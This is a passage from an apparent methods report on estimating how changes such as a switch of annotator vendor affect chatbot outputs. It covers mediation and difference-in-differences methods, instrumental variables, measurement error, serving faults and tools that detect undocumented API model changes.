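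Controlling for the reward preference in a regression does not reliably isolate the event's direct effect if something else affects both the reward preference and the outputs.

Suppose half of each chatbot's topics are in the news. On those topics, both companies' annotators reward hedging more, which raises the reward preference by a further 0.20. Both companies also add cautious lines to their system prompts, which raises hedging by 10 points. The switch has the same effects as before, and nothing else changes:

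| Topics | Change in reward preference | Change in hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed chatbot, quiet | 0.20 | 12 points |
| Exposed chatbot, in the news | 0.40 | 30 points |
| Comparison chatbot, quiet | 0 | 0 points |
| Comparison chatbot, in the news | 0.20 | 18 points |

Ordinary difference-in-differences still gives the correct total effect of 12 points, because the exposed chatbot's average is 21 points and the comparison chatbot's is 9. But controlling for the mediator means comparing topics whose reward preference changed equally. The only topics that match are the exposed chatbot's quiet topics and the comparison chatbot's news topics, which gives a direct effect of 12 − 18 = −6 points. The regression would then put the indirect effect at 18 points, whereas the true direct effect is 4 points and the true indirect effect is 8.

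The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this confounded mediator bias. It also warns that researchers can control for a consequence of the event without noticing, for example by studying education's effect on wages using only people with jobs. Dropping refusals before measuring hedging is a similar mistake. If the new annotators make a chatbot refuse the most contentious questions, the remaining questions are less contentious, and hedging may appear to fall.

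Ban, Chen and Kédagni (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Models in the Presence of Time-Varying Mediators and Lagged Outcomes*, show that the shortcut can fail even without a hidden common cause. Bias can arise if the mediator's effect changes over time, as it would if the developer trained its model for longer against the reward model after the switch, so that the same preference had more influence on the model. It can also arise if the direct effect is largest on the topics where the mediator changed most. In their simulation, the true total effect was 2 and the true direct effect was 1, but the standard estimates were biased and could have the wrong sign.

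### Applying the exposed system's mediator to the comparison

Several newer methods replace the shortcut with explicit assumptions. They were designed for data on many people, and published studies have applied them to subjects such as job training and health insurance. To use them here, researchers would treat topics as the units and measure the reward preference for each. The usual standard errors would then be too small, because all the exposed topics belong to one company. The methods also assume no spillover between topics.

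Deng and colleagues' method uses the comparison system to estimate the missing cell. In this simplified version, the reward model either favours hedged answers on a topic after the switch or doesn't:

| | Average rise in hedging, comparison chatbot | Share of comparison chatbot's topics | Share of exposed chatbot's topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model favours hedging | 22 points | 30% | 70% |
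| Reward model doesn't | 2 points | 70% | 30% |

The comparison chatbot's hedging rose by 0.3 × 22 + 0.7 × 2 = 8 points on average. With the exposed chatbot's mix of topics, it would have risen by 0.7 × 22 + 0.3 × 2 = 16 points. If the exposed chatbot's hedging actually rose by 20 points, the indirect effect is 16 − 8 = 8 and the direct effect is 20 − 16 = 4.

With a finer measure of preference and more information about each topic, researchers can get the same result by weighting. They fit a model that predicts which chatbot a topic came from, given its reward preference and other features, and give more weight to comparison topics that resemble exposed ones. Deng and colleagues combine these weights with a model of the changes in hedging, so the estimate can survive some mistakes in either. In simulations with 5,000 units and a continuous mediator, 95% confidence intervals from a simple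 additive regression contained the true indirect effect only 47% of the time. Their method's intervals contained it 93% of the time. (The simulated data included an interaction that the simple regression left out.)

Better statistics can't rescue the estimate if the assumptions behind it are wrong:

| Assumption | What it means for a vendor switch | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator-adjusted parallel trends | Without the switch, hedging would have changed equally in both chatbots on topics with the same reward preference | The exposed company was about to make its system prompt more cautious anyway |
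| No hidden common cause of the event and the mediator | Apart from recorded differences, the two chatbots' reward preferences would have been alike under the same vendor arrangement | A cautious new policy team chose the vendor and was also changing what raters reward |
| A mediator unrelated to the underlying trend | Topics that the new annotators push to a given preference would otherwise have followed the same trend as topics that would have reached it under the old ones | The new annotators reward hedging mainly on news topics, where hedging was already rising |
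| Overlap | The comparison chatbot has topics at every level of preference found in the exposed one | The new reward model favours hedging more strongly than the comparison's ever does |

The method allows for permanent differences between companies, such as one developer's long-standing caution, because these cancel out as they do in ordinary difference-in-differences.

The method cannot handle a variable that the event changes and that then affects both the mediator and the outputs, even if researchers can measure it. This seriously limits its use for vendor switches. In the 12-point example, the new guidelines changed only the demonstrations, so their effect was part of the direct effect. If they had also required raters to reward hedging, they would have influenced the outputs through both the reward model and the demonstrations, and the method could no longer separate the two paths.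 For such cases, Deng and colleagues suggest a different kind of effect, defined by drawing the mediator from a distribution instead of fixing it at each unit's own value, but they leave its extension to difference-in-differences for later work.

If the two chatbots were already diverging before the event, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Parallel trends before the event don't confirm the assumptions, though, because two of the assumptions concern reward preferences that nobody observed.

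Deng and colleagues' study of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, shows why separating direct from mediated effects can be useful. In the second year, training had no clear total effect on earnings. The estimated direct effect was positive (0.105 on their transformed earnings scale), but a small, uncertain negative effect through time spent in work (−0.035) partly offset it. By the third year the total effect was 0.283, and about two-thirds of it came through more time in work.

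Some of that mediated effect was arithmetical, because annual earnings depend on weeks worked. An AI study could make a similar mistake by using the same reward model to measure the mediator and to score the chatbot's answers for hedging. The two measures would then move together even if the company had never trained the chatbot on anything like that reward model.

### Comparing topics with the same mediator

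Huber and Oberhänsli (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences for Mediation Analysis Using Double Machine Learning*, compare exposed and comparison units that have the same mediator value after the event. They assume that an exposed topic and a comparison topic, both with a preference of 0.70, would have followed the same trend if the exposed chatbot had kept its old demonstrations. Researchers can partly check this by comparing earlier trends among such topics. But the comparison is misleading if the two topics reached 0.70 for different reasons, as the quiet topics and news topics did.

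The direct effect can be easier to estimate than the indirect one. If a permanently cautious head of policy influenced both the choice of vendor and what the ratings reward, the usual parallel trends assumption may fail. Huber and Oberhänsli show that the direct effect is still recoverable then, but the total and indirect effects need further assumptions. One is that what the ratings reward would have followed parallel trends without the switch, so researchers need measurements of it from before the switch.

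Their estimator uses machine learning to adjust for many characteristics at once, such as a topic's language and past news coverage. It splits the data into parts (four in their simulations). For each part, models trained on the other parts predict the expected outcomes and the chance of each combination of event and mediator. The estimator then combines these predictions in a formula that is not very sensitive to small errors in them. Researchers must leave out any characteristic that the event could have changed, such as answer length, since new annotators may prefer longer answers.

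Even in favourable conditions, the method needs a lot of data. In a simulation with 2,000 observations and a true indirect effect of 0.5, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.137, more than a quarter of the effect. AI Watchman's 421 topics would give much less precise estimates.

Ban and colleagues match on the mediator both before and after the event. They would compare exposed topics whose reward preference rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with comparison topics that also rose from 0.50 to 0.70. If hedging rose by 15 points on the exposed topics and 11 on the comparison topics, the direct effect for that group is 4 points. Averaging these differences over all the paths that exposed topics took gives the overall direct effect. Subtracting that from the total effect gives the indirect effect, and dividing the indirect effect by the event's effect on the mediator gives the 40 points per unit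 from the opening example.

Their method allows for permanent differences between topics and companies, but not for a hidden cause that changes over time and affects both the reward preference and the outputs. Applied to the table of quiet and news topics, it would give the same wrong answer as the regression, −6. It also fails if the new annotators moved the reward preference further than it moved on any comparison topic, because there would be no comparison topics to match. The last step, from direct to indirect effect, normally requires the mediator's average effect to stay the same over time. A longer training run against the new reward model would violate that assumption.

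An extension by Ban and colleagues allows last period's outcome to influence this period's. This may be particularly useful for AI systems, because a developer might train each model partly on its predecessor's answers.

### Matching by rank instead of by points

All these methods assume that some groups would have changed by the same number of percentage points, which is hard to believe when one topic starts with 5% hedging and another with 50%. The changes-in-changes method of Huber and colleagues compares ranks instead.

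Suppose the reward model doesn't favour hedging on an exposed topic, even after the switch. Before the switch, the topic's hedging rate was 30%, which would have put it at the 40th percentile of the comparison chatbot's topics that also lack such a preference. After the switch, the 40th percentile of those comparison topics is 36%, so the method predicts that rate for the exposed topic. If its actual rate is 41%, the direct effect on that topic is 5 points.

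Huber and colleagues simulated data in which trends depended on the starting level. A difference-in-differences method for mediators overestimated an indirect effect of 47.7 by 15.9 on average, while changes-in-changes was off by 0.4. When the trends were equal, both methods were right on average, but the changes-in-changes estimates of indirect effects were noisier.

The method requires a mediator with only two values and a continuous outcome. A hedging rate based on 20 repeats moves in steps of 5 percentage points, so it would fit only approximately. A single hidden trait, such as how contentious a topic is, must determine the ranking. The distribution of that trait within each group must not change over time, as it would if an election made most political topics more contentious. To estimate indirect effects, researchers must also assume that the event was as good as randomly assigned,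 which is hard to justify when the event is a company's choice of vendor.

### Using the event as an instrument

Researchers can avoid estimating the direct effect if they have good reason to think it is zero. The event can then serve as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the mediator and affects the outcome in no other way. The estimate is a ratio:

effect per unit of mediator = difference-in-differences in outputs / difference-in-differences in the mediator

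The condition that the event affects outputs only through the mediator is called the exclusion restriction. In the opening example the ratio is 12 / 0.20 = 60, and it is wrong because the new demonstrations violate the restriction. If effects simply add up, the error follows a formula:

ratio = true effect per unit + direct effect / change in mediator

With the example's numbers, this is 40 + 4 / 0.20 = 60. If the switch had raised the reward preference by only 0.05, the same 4 points would have given 40 + 4 / 0.05 = 120. A small violation therefore distorts the estimate most when the event barely changes the mediator. Random errors also distort it more in that case, because the ratio's denominator is close to zero.

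*Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Miyaji, 2024) sets out the other conditions. Both the outputs and the mediator need parallel trends, and the mediator must not change in anticipation of the event. The event must also push the mediator in only one direction. If a new vendor recruits many nurses, for example, it might reward hedging more on politics but less on medicine, and the ratio would be hard to interpret because it mixes the two. When the conditions hold, the ratio measures the effect only where the event changed the mediator, so topics on which both vendors' annotators agree contribute nothing.

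If several companies switch at different times, the usual regression can be as misleading here as it is for total effects. Miyaji reanalysed school reforms in Britain and Northern Ireland, using the reforms as an instrument for education. The usual regression gave a negative but statistically insignificant return to schooling. Miyaji's method, which compares two groups and two periods at a time, gave a positive return of 0.240, or 0.164 after adjusting for age.

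The exclusion restriction can be relaxed. In *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences*, Ye, Ertefaie and colleagues (2020) allow an instrument to affect the level of the outcome, as long as it doesn't affect the outcome's trend or alter the mediator's effect. One of their examples is the tobacco advertising that targeted American women from the late 1960s. Many more young women took up smoking, and thirty years later lung cancer mortality among women aged 55 and over was almost four times its 1970 rate. The rate among men did not change as dramatically. Men and women differ in many ways that affect cancer, but differences that stay constant don't explain why their trends diverged.

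Rewriting a developer's guidelines at the time of the vendor switch biases the ratio, even though having had stricter guidelines than its rivals for years does not. The exclusion restriction is most believable when a developer keeps its own guidelines and annotation software and replaces only the annotators. It is much less believable for a new law, because a company can comply without changing its ratings.

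Researchers can test the restriction on topics where the reward preference didn't move, because a jump in hedging there would suggest another path. Changes-in-changes allows a related test by estimating direct effects, which should be zero if the restriction holds. Huber and colleagues tried this on Jobs II, an American job training experiment in which only some of those offered training took part. They found no clear direct effect of the offer on depression, which supports using the offer as an instrument for taking part.

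When no such test is possible, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. If a researcher believes the other changes added 0 to 6 points, the mediated effect is 6 to 12 points, or 30 to 60 points per unit of reward preference.

### Measuring the mediator

Every method in this section needs a measurement of the mediator, which developers can get much more easily than outsiders. A developer could ask annotators from both vendors to rate the same answers under the old guidelines and then under the new ones. This would also help to show who influenced the reward model. If new instructions to raters had caused 0.05 of the 0.20 rise in the reward preference, then 0.05 × 40 = 2 of the 8 mediated points would be due to the staff who wrote the instructions. The other 6 would be due to the new annotators, provided the two causes don't interact.

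Raw reward scores are a poor way to compare versions of a reward model, because only the differences between a model's scores matter. Two separately trained models may therefore give the same answer very different scores while still ranking a pair of answers the same way. Recording which answer each model scores higher in a fixed set of pairs avoids this problem.

Outsiders have to use substitutes. Some reward models are open, but they won't reflect a company's change of vendor unless their training data includes that vendor's ratings. Published or leaked guidelines can be tied more closely to the event if they are dated. Researchers could score each version for how strongly it encourages hedging, but this would measure the instructions, not how annotators applied them. A leaked document might also be a draft that nobody used. Inferring the reward preference from the chatbot's answers would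 be circular, because those answers are the outcome.

Measuring the mediator with noise usually makes it look less important than it is. *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (2018) explains that random error leaves the event's estimated effect on the mediator correct on average, but pushes the mediator's estimated effect on the outcome towards zero. The total effect stays the same, so the part missing from the indirect effect is counted in the direct effect.

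*Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2020) describes a simple correction, which it calls tentative in its own medical setting. Researchers divide the estimated indirect effect by the measurement's reliability, the share of its variation that reflects the true mediator, and subtract the result from the total. With a reliability of 0.5, the opening example would look like this:

| | True value | Estimate with the noisy measure | After correction |
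|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Indirect effect | 8 | 4 | 4 / 0.5 = 8 |
| Direct effect | 4 | 8 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Share mediated | 67% | 33% | 67% |

A developer could estimate the reliability by measuring each topic's reward preference with two separate sets of pairs and seeing how closely the results agree.

The last row uses a formula from a paper on genetic studies, *Bias in multivariable Mendelian randomization studies due to measurement error on exposures* (2022):

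share mediated = 1 − direct effect / total effect

The proportion mediated makes sense as a share only when the mediated effect and the event's other effects have the same sign. For Job Corps in the second year, it would be about −50%.

The instrumental-variable ratio is less sensitive to random error, because it uses only the average change in the mediator. But a measure that consistently understates that change will bias it. If a substitute reward model captured only half of the real change, the denominator would be 0.10 and the ratio would double. The indirect effect would still be 8 points, because halving the change and doubling the effect per unit leaves their product the same.

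No simple correction works when the error depends on the event. If the researcher's hedged answers all imitate the old vendor's style, a reward model trained on the new vendor's ratings might score them lower because of that style. The measured preference for hedging could then fall even if the real preference rose.

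## Ruling out simultaneous and undocumented changes

If something else changes the exposed system's answers at about the time of the event, every estimate described so far will include the effect of that other change. The company may have announced a second change for the same date, or changed the model's training or instructions without announcing it. A serving fault, which is an error in the software or hardware that runs the model, can also change the answers while the model and its instructions stay the same.

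### How another change biases an estimate

In a difference-in-differences study,

estimate = true effect + other change's effect on the exposed system − other change's effect on the comparison system

For example, if the exposed system also gets a new filter that raises the share of neutral answers by 6 percentage points, the estimate is 6 points too high. A filter that lowers the share makes the estimate too low.

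The timing of a fault can reverse the direction of the error it causes. A fault that lowers neutrality by 6 points for half of the "before" period lowers the baseline by 3 points. This makes the estimate 3 points too high, even if engineers fixed the fault before the event.

Outsiders can predict the direction of the bias most easily when they know about the other change. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, limiting final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A researcher who compared answer lengths in Claude Code before and after that day would therefore have underestimated how much wordier the new model was.

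Outsiders could have separated these two changes. The new line also applied to Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, so a shift in the older model's answers there would have shown the effect of the prompt. The API was unaffected, so comparing the two models there would have shown the effect of the new model. Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models. Anthropic withdrew the new line on 20 April.

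Outsiders can only guess which way an undocumented change biases the estimate. A change with the same aim as the event will probably make the estimate too high, while an unrelated change could bias it in either direction. Some undocumented changes aren't company policy. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* lists three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt, two blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

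A serving fault that sends some requests to an old copy of the model biases the estimate towards zero. If 16% of requests after a release still reached the old model, a true effect of 15 points would appear as 12.6 points (0.84 × 15). Other faults can bias an estimate in either direction, depending on how the researcher scores damaged answers.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in August and September 2025:

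| Fault | What went wrong | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out by the 16th |
| Output corruption | The software sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September (to 28 August for Opus) |
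| Token selection | A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August (the account gives both) to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among servers then made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A fault can move a percentage measured from the model's answers by at most the share of answers it affects, so the largest possible bias rose from 0.8 points to 16 points in that hour.

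Those limits apply to the average user. Once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. A researcher who asked 20 questions in one conversation might have got 20 affected answers or none.

Customers could also use Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which the faults largely did not affect. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, and the other two faults affected neither platform. A researcher who had recorded Sonnet 4's answers through both Vertex AI and Anthropic's API could have compared them to help distinguish these faults from retraining. Retraining would normally change the answers on both platforms, whereas these faults mostly affected Anthropic's API.

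Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began to complain in early August, but the company at first struggled to distinguish their reports from normal variation. An outside researcher with 50 prompts about politics would have had little chance of diagnosing it.

### How often models change without notice

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports the most suspected changes of these sources. Its researchers sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) from 10 providers for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so there were probably 35 separate changes.

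The figure of 34 partly reflects which endpoints the team watched, but the rate also differed:

| Providers | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure | 37 | 11.3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| The other seven, which mainly serve open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |
| All | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.9 |

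OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes. An open-weight model is a stable comparison only if the researcher runs it, because another company hosting it can change the software, the hardware or the model itself.

If suspected changes occur at random at the overall rate, an endpoint has about a 6% chance of at least one in any four weeks and about a 35% chance in six months. These figures are for APIs, and a company may change its chatbot app more often.

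A second project found a higher rate. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. In one case, on 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Together AI listed this in its public changelog, but a researcher who relied on the model's name would have missed it.

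*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) looked for serving changes by checking whether 40 supposedly frozen models kept writing answers of the same length. Only eight met its standard for stability. Answers from a dated version of Claude 3 Opus, for example, became about 3% shorter each month. This is limited evidence of hidden changes. The analysis adjusts for the length of users' questions and whether they were in English, but the questions may have changed in other ways. A small Mistral model failed the standard with a trend of −1.7% a month and a standard error of 1.4, which could easily be noise.

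### How log-probability tracking works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Log-probability tracking sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records these numbers. They fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because other users' requests and differences between machines affect the arithmetic. The method therefore compares averages:

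S = (1/n) × Σ |average log probability of token i before − average after|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared in the replies. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the researchers give it the lowest value on that list. In an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Average before | Average after | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | −1.5 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
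| C | −3.0 | −3.6 | 0.6 |
| **S** | | | **1.4 / 3 = 0.47** |

To test whether chance could produce an S of 0.47, the researcher pools all the replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S of at least 0.47.

For the live endpoints, the team compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the next 24. It flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The change in the example would not have met these thresholds, so the count of 37 probably leaves out many small changes. Some of the 37 could also be false alarms, since the team had no list of real changes to check them against.

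To compare its method with two others, the team made small alterations to open-weight models:

| Test | What it compares | Cost of hourly use for a year | Accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| Model equality testing | The text of answers to 25 prompts | $146 | 0.670 |
| Algebra questions | Scores on 100 multiple-choice questions | $332 | 0.878 |

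The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. AUC is the chance that a test gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 95% intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in cost is more certain than the difference in overall accuracy.

The main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a test that doesn't need them. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable. A tiny change to the model can make one of them clearly more likely, which shows in the replies. The test reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, compared with 0.88 at $67 for the closest text-only rival.

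### Why an alarm dates a change but cannot identify it

S measures how far the numbers moved, and new weights, an edited system prompt or different graphics chips can all produce the same value. The reply to "x" also doesn't show whether the model's political answers changed. Hourly readings can date a change to within about a day, but finding its cause takes other evidence.

Sometimes the provider explains an undocumented change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detects changes by comparing the short answers a model gives to a fixed set of prompts. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Without that confirmation, a researcher might have suspected a new model.

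Tests that use only text have the same limitation. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly asked models to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours and compared how often they chose each option. When they kept DeepSeek's model the same but added an instruction such as "answer in JSON", their test detected a difference in at least 99% of audits. Claude was less sensitive to minor changes in settings.

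Their method can narrow the possibilities if the researcher already has records for the likely replacements. In simulations where one of 15 known models had replaced the advertised one, it identified the right model 98% of the time from five answers to each of five prompts. This could help show that a provider had moved a label to a known newer version. It can't identify a model with new annotators if nobody has recorded that model.

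### A log of changes and a detector

The first precaution is to log every known change to the exposed system, the comparison system and the researcher's own code. Release notes, status pages and hosting companies' changelogs are the obvious sources. Each entry should give both the date the change took effect and the date it became public. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident notice on its status page, added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September, more than two weeks after the fault began. Researchers should therefore check the log again some weeks after the study ends.

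A change can also take effect a few days before it is announced. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran a set of everyday tasks on leading models from 20 to 28 July 2026 and saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol was getting worse. On 29 July, OpenAI reported changes to the model. The timing suggests a link, but nine days is a short record, and scores in the main study also varied noticeably from day to day.

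The second precaution is to run a change detector beside the outcome measure, using the same model label, account and interface. A detector on the API would probably have missed the change in Grok's web scores. The two records can then be read together:

| Outcome | Detector | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps at the event | Alarm only at the event | The event may be responsible, but so may anything else released that day |
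| Jumps at the event | Alarm a few days earlier or later | An undocumented change or a fault is a serious rival explanation |
| Jumps at the event | No alarm | Check the researcher's own code first, then layers that the detector doesn't reach |
| Stays level | Alarm at the event | The change had no effect on this outcome, or two effects cancelled out |

A detector would have helped with the unexplained jumps in the 2024 election study, where rival companies' models seemed to change on the same day.

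Checking a detector every hour creates many chances for a false alarm. Leshin and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from successive comparisons in a way that remains valid however often someone looks. This can delay detection. Their monitor caught most deliberate changes at the next reading but took 18 readings to detect a small change in temperature.

### Placebo topics and triple differences

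Placebo topics, which the event should not affect, can reveal a broad change. A fault that corrupts text, for example, should show up in answers about gardening as well as politics.

In this invented example, the figures are changes in the percentage of answers that take no side:

| | Relevant topic | Unrelated topic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed system | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Comparison system | 2 | 1 | 1 |
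| Difference | 7 | 2 | **5** |

Ordinary difference-in-differences gives 9 − 2 = 7 points. The same calculation for the placebo topic gives 3 − 1 = 2 points, when it should give about zero. Something general seems to have changed in the exposed system. A triple difference removes it:

(9 − 3) − (2 − 1) = 5 points

The calculation assumes that, without the event, the gap between the two topics would have changed by the same amount in both systems. It therefore allows for a general shift in the exposed system and for an industry-wide shift on the relevant topic.

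The triple difference doesn't account for another change that affects only the exposed system and only the relevant topic. Suppose the developer also told its chatbot, in the same week, to avoid taking sides on politics, and this added 4 points. The triple difference would still be 5, but the vendor's effect would be only 1. This is a realistic danger because a model release usually includes several changes.

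A broad fault can also bias the triple difference if the topics start with different shares of neutral answers. For example, a fault might turn a random 10% of answers into refusals, which the researcher counts as neutral. On a topic where 60% of answers were already neutral, this adds 10% of the remaining 40, or 4 points. On a topic that started at 20%, it adds 8. If the second topic is the placebo, the triple difference is 4 points too low, so researchers should pick a placebo topic with a similar starting share.

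The extra subtraction also makes the estimate noisier. If the four changes are estimated independently, each with a standard error of 1 point, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the ordinary estimate and 2 points for the triple difference.

### Repeated events and questions to the provider

Coincidence is a less plausible explanation if the same kind of event has the same effect at several companies. Suppose three developers switch vendors in different months and the true effect is 5 points each time, but one developer also makes an undocumented change that adds 6. The estimates are 5, 5 and 11. Their average is 7, but the median is still 5. At the rate of suspected changes given earlier, the chance that all three switches fall in a four-week window with an undocumented change is about 0.03%, if the changes are independent.

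Studying more events does not solve the problem when the other change is a normal part of the event. If every developer rewrites its guidelines when it changes vendor, every estimate will mix the effect of the new vendor with the effect of the new guidelines. Researchers should look for events without the accompanying change, such as a vendor switch where the developer kept its guidelines, and compare the estimates with those from the other events.

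The remaining step is to ask the provider. The log-probability team contacted several companies about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Providers may be more likely to answer a narrow question, such as whether the weights, instructions or hardware changed on a particular endpoint between two dates. A company that wants to protect its methods could answer that without describing the change.

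### How large a violation would erase the result

Some doubt about parallel trends will remain even after these checks. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) proposes asking how badly the assumption would have to fail before the result disappeared.

One version sets the limit using changes before the event. Let B be the largest month-to-month change in the gap between the systems in that period. The researcher assumes that, after the event, other causes could have moved the gap by at most M × B each month, and tries different values of M. For example, M = 2 allows monthly movements up to twice as large as the largest one seen before the event.

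Suppose the gap behind the 5-point triple difference had moved by 0.4, −1.0 and 0.6 points in the months before the event, so B = 1. If the estimate is 5 points both one month and three months after the event, the possible effects are:

| M | After one month | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 to 6 | 2 to 8 |
| 2 | 3 to 7 | −1 to 11 |
| 5 | 0 to 10 | −10 to 20 |

The range widens with time because violations can add up. After one month it includes zero only when M reaches 5, but after three months it does so at about 1.7. Random error lowers these thresholds. With a standard error of 1.5, the usual 95% interval starts at about 2 points, so M = 2 would be roughly enough to extend the one-month range to zero. The full method also accounts for uncertainty in the earlier movements.

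Another version, suited to slow drift, extends the earlier trend and limits how much its slope could change from one month to the next. A limit of zero means the trend would have continued in a straight line, as an interrupted time series assumes.

Both versions need several measurements from before the event, which the Grok comparison lacked. The first can also be falsely reassuring if the measurements barely moved in the earlier months, because a filter installed on the day of a release could easily have an effect ten times as large as any earlier movement.

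Testing specific rival explanations therefore also helps. If 60% of answers were neutral before the event, a fault that made every affected answer neutral would have to affect 12.5% of requests to raise that figure by 5 points. Anthropic's routing fault affected more than 12.5% of requests in its worst hour. At its original rate of 0.8%, it would have added only about 0.3 points, even if it had made every affected answer neutral. The fault would also have had to leave answers on the unrelated topic unchanged to produce the triple difference.

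### What developers would have to disclose

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that outsiders often can't tell new weights from revised safety policies, serving changes or ordinary randomness. In their own small test, Sonnet 4 wrote database code that passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced infrastructure change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance could also explain the difference.

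To separate the causes, researchers would need dated records of each layer:

| Record | What it would help to separate |
|---|---|
| An identifier for the weights behind each model name, on each platform | Retraining from changes to instructions or serving |
| Every version of the system prompt and filters, with start and end dates | Direct instructions from the influence of annotators |
| The share of ratings from each vendor in each training run, by topic and language | A vendor's effect from that of the rest of a release |
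| Dated guidelines for raters and for people who write demonstrations | Annotators' preferences from the developer's instructions |
| Reward models used in each run and the weight given to each | A change in ratings from a change in how much they count |
| Hardware, serving software and routing changes, with the share of requests affected | Serving faults from deliberate changes |
| Rollout dates and the share of users in each test group | Gradual effects from gradual exposure |
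| Results of tests that add or remove one change at a time | The parts of a package released on one day |

Much of this could be public without revealing trade secrets. A developer could call its suppliers "vendor A" and "vendor B", and publish a code that changes whenever the weights do. Anthropic's accounts of its faults already give dates, affected models and, for the routing fault, shares of requests, but they concern the quality of answers and do not measure political neutrality or refusals. For outcomes like these, developers would also have to keep old versions available to researchers, with their original prompts and settings, so that researchers could ask questions whose answers nobody had recorded.
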